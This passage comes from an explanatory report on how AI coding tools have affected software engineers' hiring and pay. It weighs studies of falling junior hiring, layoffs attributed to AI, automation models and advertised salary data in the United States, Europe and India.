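The exposed occupations include software development and office jobs such as customer service. The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out all computer occupations. The study is therefore about AI and young workers in general, and its 19 percent figure is not an estimate for software engineers. It still finds the same combination of fewer junior hires and steady employment for experienced people, using a different method and more recent data.

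Part of the gap between the occupations most and least exposed to AI may have other causes. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, for instance, and schooling during the pandemic might have left young graduates less well prepared. Adjusting for education cuts the gap from 18 to 9 percentage points. But the adjustment could also remove some of AI's real effect, because AI is especially good at the kind of knowledge taught in formal education.

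The pandemic boom is a weaker explanation. Employment in exposed occupations rose unusually fast in 2020, then fell back to its earlier position relative to other occupations by late 2022. If the boom were the whole explanation, the decline should have stopped then, but it continued for more than three years.

The gap is also much smaller in the government's American Community Survey, at about 2 percentage points from 2022 to 2024, compared with 13 in the payroll data. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a summary of the new results, attributes most of the discrepancy to education, health care and public administration. Most software engineers work in other sectors, so the discrepancy matters less for conclusions about them.

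Employment of young workers fell most in occupations where people mainly ask AI to carry out tasks for them, and held up better where people mainly use it to help with their own work. Coding agents move programming towards having AI carry out the tasks, which gives some reason to expect a larger effect than the one Raymond and Dillon found for an assistant.

### Why other studies find more hiring

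Some studies find that companies that adopt AI hire more engineers. Researchers at LinkedIn and GitHub compared about 26,000 companies between 2018 and 2024. Those that adopted Copilot were 3 to 5 percent more likely to hire a software engineer in a given month than similar companies that did not. *How AI coding assistants are reshaping enterprise demand for skills*, Amor's interview with Mar Carpanelli, one of the researchers, gives the figure for entry-level engineers as 6.6 percent.

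*A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) matched AI payments by 21,559 American firms with data on their staff. The firms that spent most on AI increased their employment by roughly 10 percent after adopting it, and their entry-level employment by 12 percent. Firms that spent little showed no significant change.

Both results could arise even if AI had no effect on hiring. For example, two hypothetical companies each have 1,000 engineers at the start of 2021. One is growing fast and later buys Copilot, which in this example has no effect.

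| | Future adopter | Other company |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers at the start of 2021 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Hired in 2021 | 350 | 200 |
| Hired in each later year | 150 | 150 |
| Leave each year | 150 | 150 |
| Engineers from the end of 2021 | 1,200 | 1,050 |

Hiring fell by 57 percent at the adopter and by 25 percent at the other company when the periods before and after 2022 are compared, so AI appears to destroy jobs. But headcount has grown since the start of 2021, by 20 percent at the adopter and 5 percent at the other company, and by that measure AI appears to create jobs.

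Raymond and Dillon show that this happens in real data. Without using their natural experiment, they compared companies that adopted Copilot with companies that never did, before and after ChatGPT's release. By this method, adopters' technical hiring fell by 10.1 percent relative to the others, while their technical headcount rose by 6.7 percent. The adopters had hired much faster in 2021, slowed their hiring more sharply in 2022 and kept most of the people they had hired.

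The LinkedIn researchers tried to avoid this problem by matching adopters with similar companies, and a test based on share prices gave no sign that adopters were simply doing better financially. They also found larger effects at companies where more engineers used Copilot, but the fastest-growing companies may also buy the most licences, which makes this weaker evidence than it looks. Carpanelli told Amor that early adopters tend to be better resourced and more technically mature, and that this partly explains the extra hiring. She also thinks agents could shift demand towards senior engineers.

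The results also depend on what the researchers counted. The LinkedIn study measures the chance that a company hires at least one engineer in a month, so a company that went from hiring 20 engineers a month to 15 would show no change. Raymond and Dillon found no change in the chance of any technical hiring either, but they did find a fall in the number of people hired.

Still, the studies with positive results could be partly right. Raymond and Dillon's 29 percent figure applies to companies that adopted Copilot because a review made it convenient. The most enthusiastic companies did not wait for a review, and some may have used AI to launch new products and hired people to build them.

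The end of the hiring boom also leads studies that compare periods or occupations to overstate AI's effect. Even at companies that did not adopt Copilot during the study, monthly hiring of technical workers fell from 2.7 to 1.8 percent of the technical workforce between January 2022 and December 2024.

Across the companies in the study, technical hiring fell by 29 percent between 2022 and 2024. Raymond and Dillon attribute between 10 and 51 percent of that decline to Copilot. The low figure includes only the average effect of reaching a review. They get the high figure by assuming that every company that adopted Copilot cut hiring as much as those that adopted it because of their review. Even on that assumption, about half the decline had other causes. If the same is true of the whole country, something other than coding assistants explains a good part of Crane and Soto's missing 500,000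 jobs.

### Job postings in late 2026

Demand for engineers at technology companies has recently stopped recovering. *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) tracks openings at more than 9,000 of these companies worldwide. Open engineering roles grew by 29 percent in 2024 and 15 percent in 2025, but by only 2.5 percent in the year to November 2026. Fewer roles were open in November than in March.

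Actual hiring looks worse. American companies hired about 113,000 software engineers in the year to April 2026, less than half the 239,000 they hired at the peak in 2022. The number has fallen every year since then.

Since January 2024, openings worldwide have risen by 44 percent, while hiring in the United States has fallen by 17 percent. Rachitsky concludes that good engineers are getting harder to find, but companies may be filling more of the posts in other countries. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI leads employers to post more jobs they have less intention of filling. In the Copilot study, vacancies did not stay open any longer. Hiring figures are therefore a better guide to demand than postings.

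In October, Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) gave a more positive figure, a 15 percent rise in American software listings, led by senior and AI-related roles. Rachitsky's count leaves out banks, hospitals and manufacturers, so hiring by their in-house teams may explain some of the difference. The Tech Times article also reports a 20 percent fall in young developers' employment.

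Since the start of 2023, openings for product managers have grown by 56 percent and openings for engineers by 43 percent. This fits the evidence that AI has sped up coding more than it has sped up deciding what to build.

Job postings also show the shift away from beginners. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Young workers were sold the idea that AI would let anyone do* that the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and the charity Girls Who Code analysed tens of millions of postings.

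| Experience asked for in software-developer postings | Early 2022 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two years or less | 19.3% | 14.1% |
| Ten years or more | 10.7% | 15.9% |
| All other postings | 70.0% | 70.0% |

The shares at the top and bottom have almost exactly swapped, while the middle share has not changed. Entry-level developer postings have fallen by nearly 30 percent since ChatGPT's release. Shrinidhi Rao, who worked on the analysis, told Lichtenberg that "the bar is going up", and Raymond and Dillon found the same when they looked at qualifications.

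AI cannot explain the whole shift. Postings for people with ten years' experience had already overtaken postings for beginners by early 2023, when Copilot's enterprise version had just gone on sale. Employers often cut junior hiring first when business slows, and technical hiring had been falling since March 2022. Rao accepts that earlier overhiring contributed, but argues that it can't explain the size of the decline or similar declines among paralegals and marketing assistants. The gap between postings for experienced workers and beginners has kept widening since 2023, which also suggests that the end of the boom isn't the only cause.

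Fewer junior hires now could mean fewer experienced engineers later, because people learn to review code and design systems on the job. Companies that save money now by hiring fewer beginners may later have to compete for a small number of experienced engineers and pay them more, unless agents can do the senior work by then.

### Layoffs blamed on AI

If employers are adjusting mainly by hiring less, the much-publicised layoffs attributed to AI need another explanation. Narayanan and Kapoor examined several and concluded that companies were using AI as a respectable excuse, a practice known as AI washing. They describe three cases from 2026:

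- Block, the payments company behind Cash App, cut 4,000 jobs in February. Its founder, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made smaller teams possible and cited improvements in the models in late 2025. But Block had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure.
- Snap, which makes Snapchat, cut about 1,000 jobs in April and gave AI as the main reason. An activist investor had been demanding lower costs, and Snap has lost money in every full year since it went public in 2017.
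- Intuit announced 3,000 cuts in May, alongside deals with Anthropic and OpenAI. The press linked the two, but its chief executive said that "none of it had to do with AI". The company was removing layers of management and jobs that mostly involved coordination, much as GitLab did in the same month.

The case against AI as the cause of the job cuts is strongest for Intuit, because the company denied that AI was the reason, and fairly strong for Snap. Snap's cuts included 150 jobs of various kinds in its augmented-reality division. If AI had been the reason, programmers across the whole company would probably have lost their jobs.

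Block's layoffs are harder to judge. Narayanan and Kapoor show that the company had other reasons to cut costs, and they quote an employee who saw only limited gains from AI. But a company that needs to save money may cut more deeply if it believes AI can do some of the work, so a layoff can have both causes.

Filings from New York support the sceptics. Companies there must notify the state of mass layoffs, and since March 2025 the form has included a box to tick if AI is a reason. None of the more than 160 companies that filed in the first year ticked it. By late May 2026 one company, the coffee company Nespresso, had done so. Its layoffs accounted for 46 of about 25,000 affected workers, or 0.2 percent.

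That figure is probably too low, since companies report their own reasons and gain nothing by telling a regulator that they replaced people with software. They may have good reason to tell investors that, however. In one survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 59 percent of American hiring managers admitted to emphasising AI when they explained layoffs or hiring freezes because it was received better than financial trouble.

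The payroll data don't depend on what companies choose to say, and up to June 2026 they show no rise in departures from exposed occupations. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention work by Hyman and others that found signs of higher layoff rates among graduates in exposed jobs in California.

Some companies are cutting jobs because of what they expect AI to do. In a Harvard Business Review survey of more than 1,000 executives, 21 percent said they had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, and another 39 percent had made small or moderate ones. Only 2 percent had made large cuts because of AI they were already using. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as a sign that executives believe misleading stories about AI.

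But when companies cut jobs because they expect AI to save work, AI has still caused the cuts, even if it has not yet raised anyone's output. The fall in junior hiring may also have been anticipatory. Raymond and Dillon cannot tell whether managers were responding to work that Copilot had already saved or to savings they expected later. Companies that cut early will have to start hiring again if the savings do not arrive, but the cuts will last if agents take over the work as planned.

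## What has happened to engineers' pay

American engineers' advertised pay has risen since AI coding tools arrived, especially for experienced engineers. Lichtenberg reports the pay figures from the Burning Glass Institute and Girls Who Code study. Between early 2022 and early 2026, the median salary advertised for senior software developers rose from $137,000 to $173,000. For beginners it rose from about $95,000 to $114,000, down from a peak of about $118,000 in late 2025.

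Employers use the same AI tools alongside both groups. Whether a tool raises or lowers someone's pay depends on which part of their job it takes over and how hard it is to find people who can do the rest.

### When automation makes the rest of a job more valuable

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models a job as a set of tasks that must all go well for the result to be worth much. For example, excellent code is worth little if nobody can install it. The name comes from the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

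Imas and Shukla set out the model step by step. A worker divides *h* hours among *n* tasks. The quality of each task is the worker's productivity, *a*, multiplied by the hours spent on it, and output is the product of all the qualities. If the worker divides the time evenly:

output = (*ah*/*n*)ⁿ

The firm then automates *k* of the tasks, and AI does each of them at quality *θ*. The worker now has all *h* hours for the other *n* − *k* tasks:

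output = *θ*ᵏ × (*ah*/(*n* − *k*))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Suppose an engineer divides a 40-hour week equally among designing, coding, testing and releasing. Ten hours on a task produces a quality of 1, and output is the product of the four qualities, 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. If AI takes over the coding and does it equally well, the engineer has 13.3 hours for each of the other tasks. The quality of each rises to 1.33, and output rises to 1.33 × 1.33 × 1.33, or about 2.37.

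| Tasks done by AI | Engineer's hours per remaining task | Output if AI quality is 0.5 | Output if AI quality is 0.8 | Output if AI quality is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 13.3 | 1.19 | 1.90 | 2.37 |
| 2 | 20 | 1.00 | 2.56 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 40 | 0.50 | 2.05 | 4.00 |
| 4 | none | 0.06 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

AI that codes only half as well as the engineer still raises output slightly, because the engineer can focus on the other tasks and do them better. Imas and Shukla call this the focus effect. It can raise pay, because the employer would now lose more output if the engineer left.

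The most an employer would pay is the difference between output with the engineer and the output of AI alone. At an AI quality of 1, that difference is 3, up from 1 before AI. If each unit of output keeps its value and AI costs nothing, the difference keeps growing until AI is three times as good at every task as the engineer originally was. It then shrinks, reaching zero at a quality of 4, when AI does each task as well as the engineer could by spending the whole week on it.

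The model overstates what people achieve with the time they save. Engineers rarely find as many faults in a second ten hours of testing as in the first ten. At the firms Chen and Stratton studied, much of the time saved on coding also went into reviewing more code, which left engineers less time to improve designs.

The number of tasks in a job also matters. Imas and Shukla point out that a firm gains most from automating the last remaining task in a job, because it no longer has to pay the worker. That puts beginners at more risk than experienced engineers, because coding makes up more of a beginner's job.

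### When AI takes over the scarce skill

The O-ring model leaves out workers entering the field. When AI takes over the scarce skill, more people can do the remaining work, and their entry lowers pay.

David Autor and Neil Thompson, whose argument Steele and Cruz use, compared two office jobs that computers changed over 40 years. Ifeng Tech's *AI暂时还没抢走你的工作，但已经在冲击你的钱包* (2026), a Chinese summary of a CNBC report, gives their figures:

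| Occupation | Change in employment | Change in pay |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | −32% | +39% |
| Inventory clerks | +175% | −13% |

Computers took over the simpler part of accounting clerks' work, but the skilled part of inventory clerks' work. Inventory clerks are the closest precedent for Harvey's forecast of more engineering jobs at lower pay.

AI can both aid and replace workers within one occupation. In *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, Davis distinguishes textbook knowledge from knowledge that comes with experience. Textbook knowledge is the most expert thing a new graduate can offer, but it is the routine part of an experienced worker's job. In software, a graduate may know the standard ways to sort a list, while a colleague with 15 years' experience knows why nobody should restart the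 billing system at the end of the month. An AI tool trained on public code is much better at work that requires only textbook knowledge.

This seems to conflict with the early experiments, in which coding assistants helped novices most. Benzell and Myers (2026), in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, suggest a way to reconcile the two. In many of the cases they model, inequality between workers first falls and then rises as a technology improves.

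Suppose an engineer's output is coding skill multiplied by judgement. A beginner scores 4 for coding and 2 for judgement, and a senior engineer scores 6 for both, so their outputs are 8 and 36. With AI that codes at level 6, the beginner's output rises to 12 and the senior engineer's stays at 36, so the gap narrows from 28 to 24. With AI that codes at level 12, their outputs rise to 24 and 72, and the gap widens to 48. Once AI codes better than both of them, they differ only in judgement, and the gap in their output grows as the AI improves.

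### Advertised pay by seniority

The Burning Glass figures fit this account, although the gap between senior developers' and beginners' advertised pay has widened only modestly. Senior developers' pay was 44 percent higher in early 2022 and 52 percent higher in early 2026. After adjusting for the roughly 15 percent rise in American consumer prices over those four years, advertised pay rose by about 10 percent for senior developers and 4 percent for beginners.

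Beginners' pay fell by about 3 percent, from $118,000 to $114,000, and by more after inflation. The fall covers only a few months, which is too short to call a trend. Across all American jobs, advertised pay rose by 2.4 percent in the year to June 2026, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, but it has lagged behind prices since the middle of 2025.

Part of the longer rise may come from a change in who publishes salaries. California and Washington, home to many of the best-paying software companies, began requiring employers to put pay ranges in job advertisements in January 2023. If those companies were missing from the early figures, advertised pay would have appeared to rise when they joined. The change could have affected both groups, so the widening gap is better evidence than the increase in either group's pay.

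Indeed's own data cover a broader set of jobs. Tech Times UK's *AI Is Cutting Jobs While AI-Exposed Pay Rises* (2026) summarises a September report in which Indeed sorted occupations by how much of their work generative AI could change. Since the start of 2021, advertised pay has risen by 46 percent in the most exposed occupations, 41 percent in moderately exposed ones and 25 percent in the least exposed. Across all jobs, it has risen by 39 percent.

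Much of the 46 percent increase is inflation. Consumer prices rose by about a quarter between early 2021 and late 2025 and have risen further since, so the real increase is less than 17 percent. The increase is also only about 5 percent more than for all jobs. The most exposed group includes IT support, marketing, banking and finance as well as software development, so the 46 percent figure is not a measure of engineers' pay.

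The job site Indeed estimates that jobs exposed to AI have gained a pay premium of 5.7 percent since ChatGPT appeared. The premium falls to 4.7 percent when Indeed compares the same job titles over time. When it also adjusts for seniority, the premium is 2.4 percent, which is not statistically significant.

In the most exposed occupations, the entry-level share of postings fell from 29 to 10 percent between 2021 and 2026, while the senior share rose from 22 to 47 percent. Senior jobs pay more, with or without AI, so this shift raises average pay. It is a simpler explanation for the drop from 5.7 to 2.4 percent than the one Duprey (2026) gives in *AI Is Hollowing Out Software Jobs*, which is that employers are paying for experience in directing AI systems.

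Duprey's figures for senior jobs alone are better evidence. Advertised pay for senior jobs rose by 45 percent in exposed occupations and 28 percent in less exposed ones. A change in the mix of junior and senior postings can't explain that difference. However, Indeed calls the pattern by seniority only suggestive, because most of the estimates behind it are not statistically significant.

Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) describes growth in advertised pay for software development as volatile but trending upward to December 2025. Employers have also remained interested in experienced people. Indeed Hiring Lab found that senior roles accounted for 71 percent of the increase in software postings in the year to May 2026, and jobs with AI in the title accounted for 37 percent.

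That second figure suggests that senior engineers' pay is also higher because some employers are bidding for people to build AI products, which would raise pay even if coding tools made nobody more productive. Employers also can't quickly find more people with ten years' experience. The supply of engineers as a whole responds strongly to pay because students can choose the subject, but a student who starts today will not be a senior engineer until the late 2030s. Until then, any extra demand for senior engineers will mostly raise their pay rather than their number.

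### How hiring fewer beginners raises average pay

Average pay can rise when nobody gets a raise. Suppose a company has 100 engineers, 20 of its beginners leave, and it doesn't replace them:

| | Salary | Engineers before | Engineers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | $100,000 | 30 | 10 |
| Mid-career | $150,000 | 50 | 50 |
| Senior | $200,000 | 20 | 20 |
| Wage bill | | $14.5 million | $12.5 million |
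| Average pay | | $145,000 | $156,250 |

Average pay rises by 8 percent while the wage bill falls by 14 percent. If the company then cut every remaining salary by 5 percent, average pay would still be 2 percent higher than at the start.

The actual change has been slower than in the example. *Artificial Intelligence Isn't Killing the Software Engineer (Yet)*, by the compensation-software firm Pave, uses data on the staff of the firm's customers. Between late 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, beginners fell from 22.9 to 16.7 percent of software engineers at these companies, and senior engineers rose from 9.1 to 11.6 percent. With the salaries in the example, that shift would raise average pay by 3 percent.

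The most encouraging official figure is for computer systems design, the industry that employs the most American developers. Davis reports that average weekly pay there has risen by 16.7 percent since the autumn of 2022, compared with 7.5 percent nationwide, a gain of about 9 percent relative to the national average. If the shift away from beginners raised average pay by 3 percent, it would explain a third of that gain, and more if the shift began before late 2023. The industry figure also includes managers and sales staff, whose pay may have moved differently.

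The composition effect would have to be three times as large as Pave's shares imply to turn the gain into a loss. Employment in computer systems design fell by 5 percent over the same period. The industry's wage bill (headcount times average pay) rose by about 11 percent, compared with 10 percent for the whole country, where employment grew by 2.5 percent. The industry is paying fewer people, but its total pay has kept up with the rest of the economy, which could hardly have happened if software spending had collapsed as Palihapitiya predicted.

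These averages leave out people who would have become engineers but did not, such as a graduate who takes a $60,000 job in another field instead of a $100,000 programming job. Data that follow people instead of jobs avoid this problem. Dodini and Smith report in *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact* that Texas state records point to an effect of AI on recent graduates' employment and earnings. They do not say how large the effect on earnings is, and their data cover graduates in all subjects, so the finding is only weak evidence about would-be engineers.

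### Whether exposure to AI lowers pay

Two studies comparing pay across American occupations have conflicting results. Davis plotted wage growth since autumn 2022 against exposure to AI in 205 occupations and found no relationship. He then divided the occupations by their experience premium, the percentage by which experienced workers' pay exceeds new entrants'. The median premium is 40 percent, but it is less than 10 percent for fast-food cooks and more than 100 percent for lawyers.

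He measured how much yearly wage growth changes when an occupation's exposure is one standard deviation higher, which is a typical difference between occupations:

| Experience premium | Change in yearly wage growth |
|---|---|
| None | −0.28 percentage points |
| 40% (the median) | −0.05 percentage points |
| Higher than in 90% of occupations | +0.2 percentage points |

Davis's estimates associate exposure to AI with slower wage growth in occupations where experience raises pay only a little, and with somewhat faster growth where it raises pay a lot. The association changes from negative to positive at an experience premium of about 49 percent. Developers' advertised salaries in 2022 imply a premium of 44 percent, so the estimates predict almost no change for the occupation as a whole. The comparison is rough because Davis used official wage estimates instead of advertised salaries. His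 results are also correlations, and they don't track beginners and experienced workers separately within an occupation.

Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, found that AI is holding pay down. They measured exposure to AI by what people use Anthropic's Claude models for, whereas Davis used an index of what AI could do. They compared occupations before and after 2023 in official data for 2015 to 2025. Real pay grew 6.7 percentage points less in highly exposed occupations than in others. They found no effect on employment and concluded that firms are taking their gains from AI by limiting raises instead of cutting staff.

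Some of their exposed occupations are close to software engineering. ITHome's *新研究：AI对就业市场的真正威胁不是失业，而是让加薪更困难* (2026) reports that real pay fell 6.1 percent for computer programmers, 2.9 percent for software testers and 2.7 percent for database architects from 2022 to 2024. Official statistics count programmers, who mostly write code from other people's designs, separately from the much larger group of software developers. If AI is replacing the scarce skill anywhere in the industry, it would be in a job that is mainly coding.

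These changes are not adjusted for other influences on pay, some of which had larger effects. Real pay for radio announcers and disc jockeys, who have little exposure to AI, fell by 52 percent in the same two years. The programmers' figures also end in 2024, before coding agents came into wide use, and they include the end of the pandemic hiring boom.

The main result is also fragile. Ifeng Tech reports that only 11 of the 321 occupations in the study count as highly exposed. Ben Zipperer, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, thinks that is too few to support a convincing conclusion. He adds that if AI makes software cheaper to develop, companies may spend the savings on other kinds of staff. Pay in exposed jobs would then look worse partly because pay in other jobs had risen.

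Even if its findings are correct, the study provides little evidence about most engineers. Edlich and Slok found that the loss was concentrated among the lowest earners, with no significant effect on the highest earners, who include most software developers. Splitting 11 occupations by income also leaves only a few in each group, so neither finding is well established.

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, told CNBC that there is still no convincing evidence of a significant effect on pay in any industry or group. He expects the eventual effect in the United States to fall more on pay than on employment, because workers change jobs often and have a weak safety net. That is plausible for people who must accept whatever job is available. For engineers, Khanna and Morales's estimates suggest that the effect would fall more on employment, because people have been quick to enter or avoid the occupation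 as pay changed.

### What salary figures miss

Advertised salaries leave out stock, which is a large part of pay at many technology companies. Suppose a company offers new engineers a salary of $170,000 and stock worth $50,000 a year. If it halves the stock, total pay falls by 11 percent, but the advertised salary is still $170,000.

A falling share price can cut existing staff's pay in the same way, without any decision by their employer. Intuit's shares had fallen 58 percent by late November. For an engineer there with the same package at the start of 2026, stock would have fallen to $21,000 a year and total pay by 13 percent. At Palo Alto Networks, whose shares rose 89 percent, the same engineer would have gained $44,500. An engineer's choice of employer could therefore affect income in 2026 more than several years of raises.

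A company can also offer someone a lower rank. If a person who would once have been hired as a senior engineer at $173,000 is instead hired into a mid-career post at $150,000, they earn 13 percent less, even though the advertised salary for each rank stays the same.

Salaries change slowly because employers seldom cut them. Suppose a company pays 100 engineers $150,000 each, loses 12 of them in a year and hires replacements for 10 percent less, while everyone else gets a 3 percent raise. Average pay rises 1.4 percent, to $152,160, even though the market rate for a new engineer has fallen 10 percent. A payroll survey would take several years to show the full fall.

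Slow adjustment can also hide pay increases. Human Resources Director's *AI skills carry a nearly $18,000 premium, but pay bands aren’t budging* (2026) uses data from the staffing company Randstad and the labour-market firm Lightcast. It reports that employers are paying much of the premium for AI skills through bonuses and performance pay, while official salary ranges lag behind. An engineer who gets such a bonus earns more than salary data show, but the employer can withdraw the bonus more easily than a raise.

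### Europe and India

Most of the evidence on engineers' pay comes from the United States. Indeed Hiring Lab's *Global Labor Market Workforce Trends* (2026) reports that growth in advertised pay for all jobs was broadly stable up to January 2026 in France, Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom. AI has therefore probably not had a large effect on European pay in general so far, but engineers are too small a part of the workforce for a change in their pay to show up in those figures.

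In India, many workers have not received the large premiums that employers advertise for AI skills. In an Indeed survey described in IANS's *Over 50 pc AI-exposed workers see stagnant pay despite hiring premiums* (2026), 66 percent of employers said they offered significantly higher salaries for AI roles. Among professionals who work with AI every day, 36 percent reported no change in pay and 18 percent reported a fall, so with any inflation, more than half of them are worse off in real terms.

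The survey covers professionals in general, and self-reported pay is less reliable than payroll records. But its results fit the slow pay growth at Indian services firms. They differ from the American pattern in that companies in India, according to the job site Indeed, were paying more to attract new staff while the pay of their existing mid-career and senior employees fell behind. An experienced engineer there may have to change employers to get the premium, at a time when the largest services firms are shedding people with 5 to 12 years' experience.
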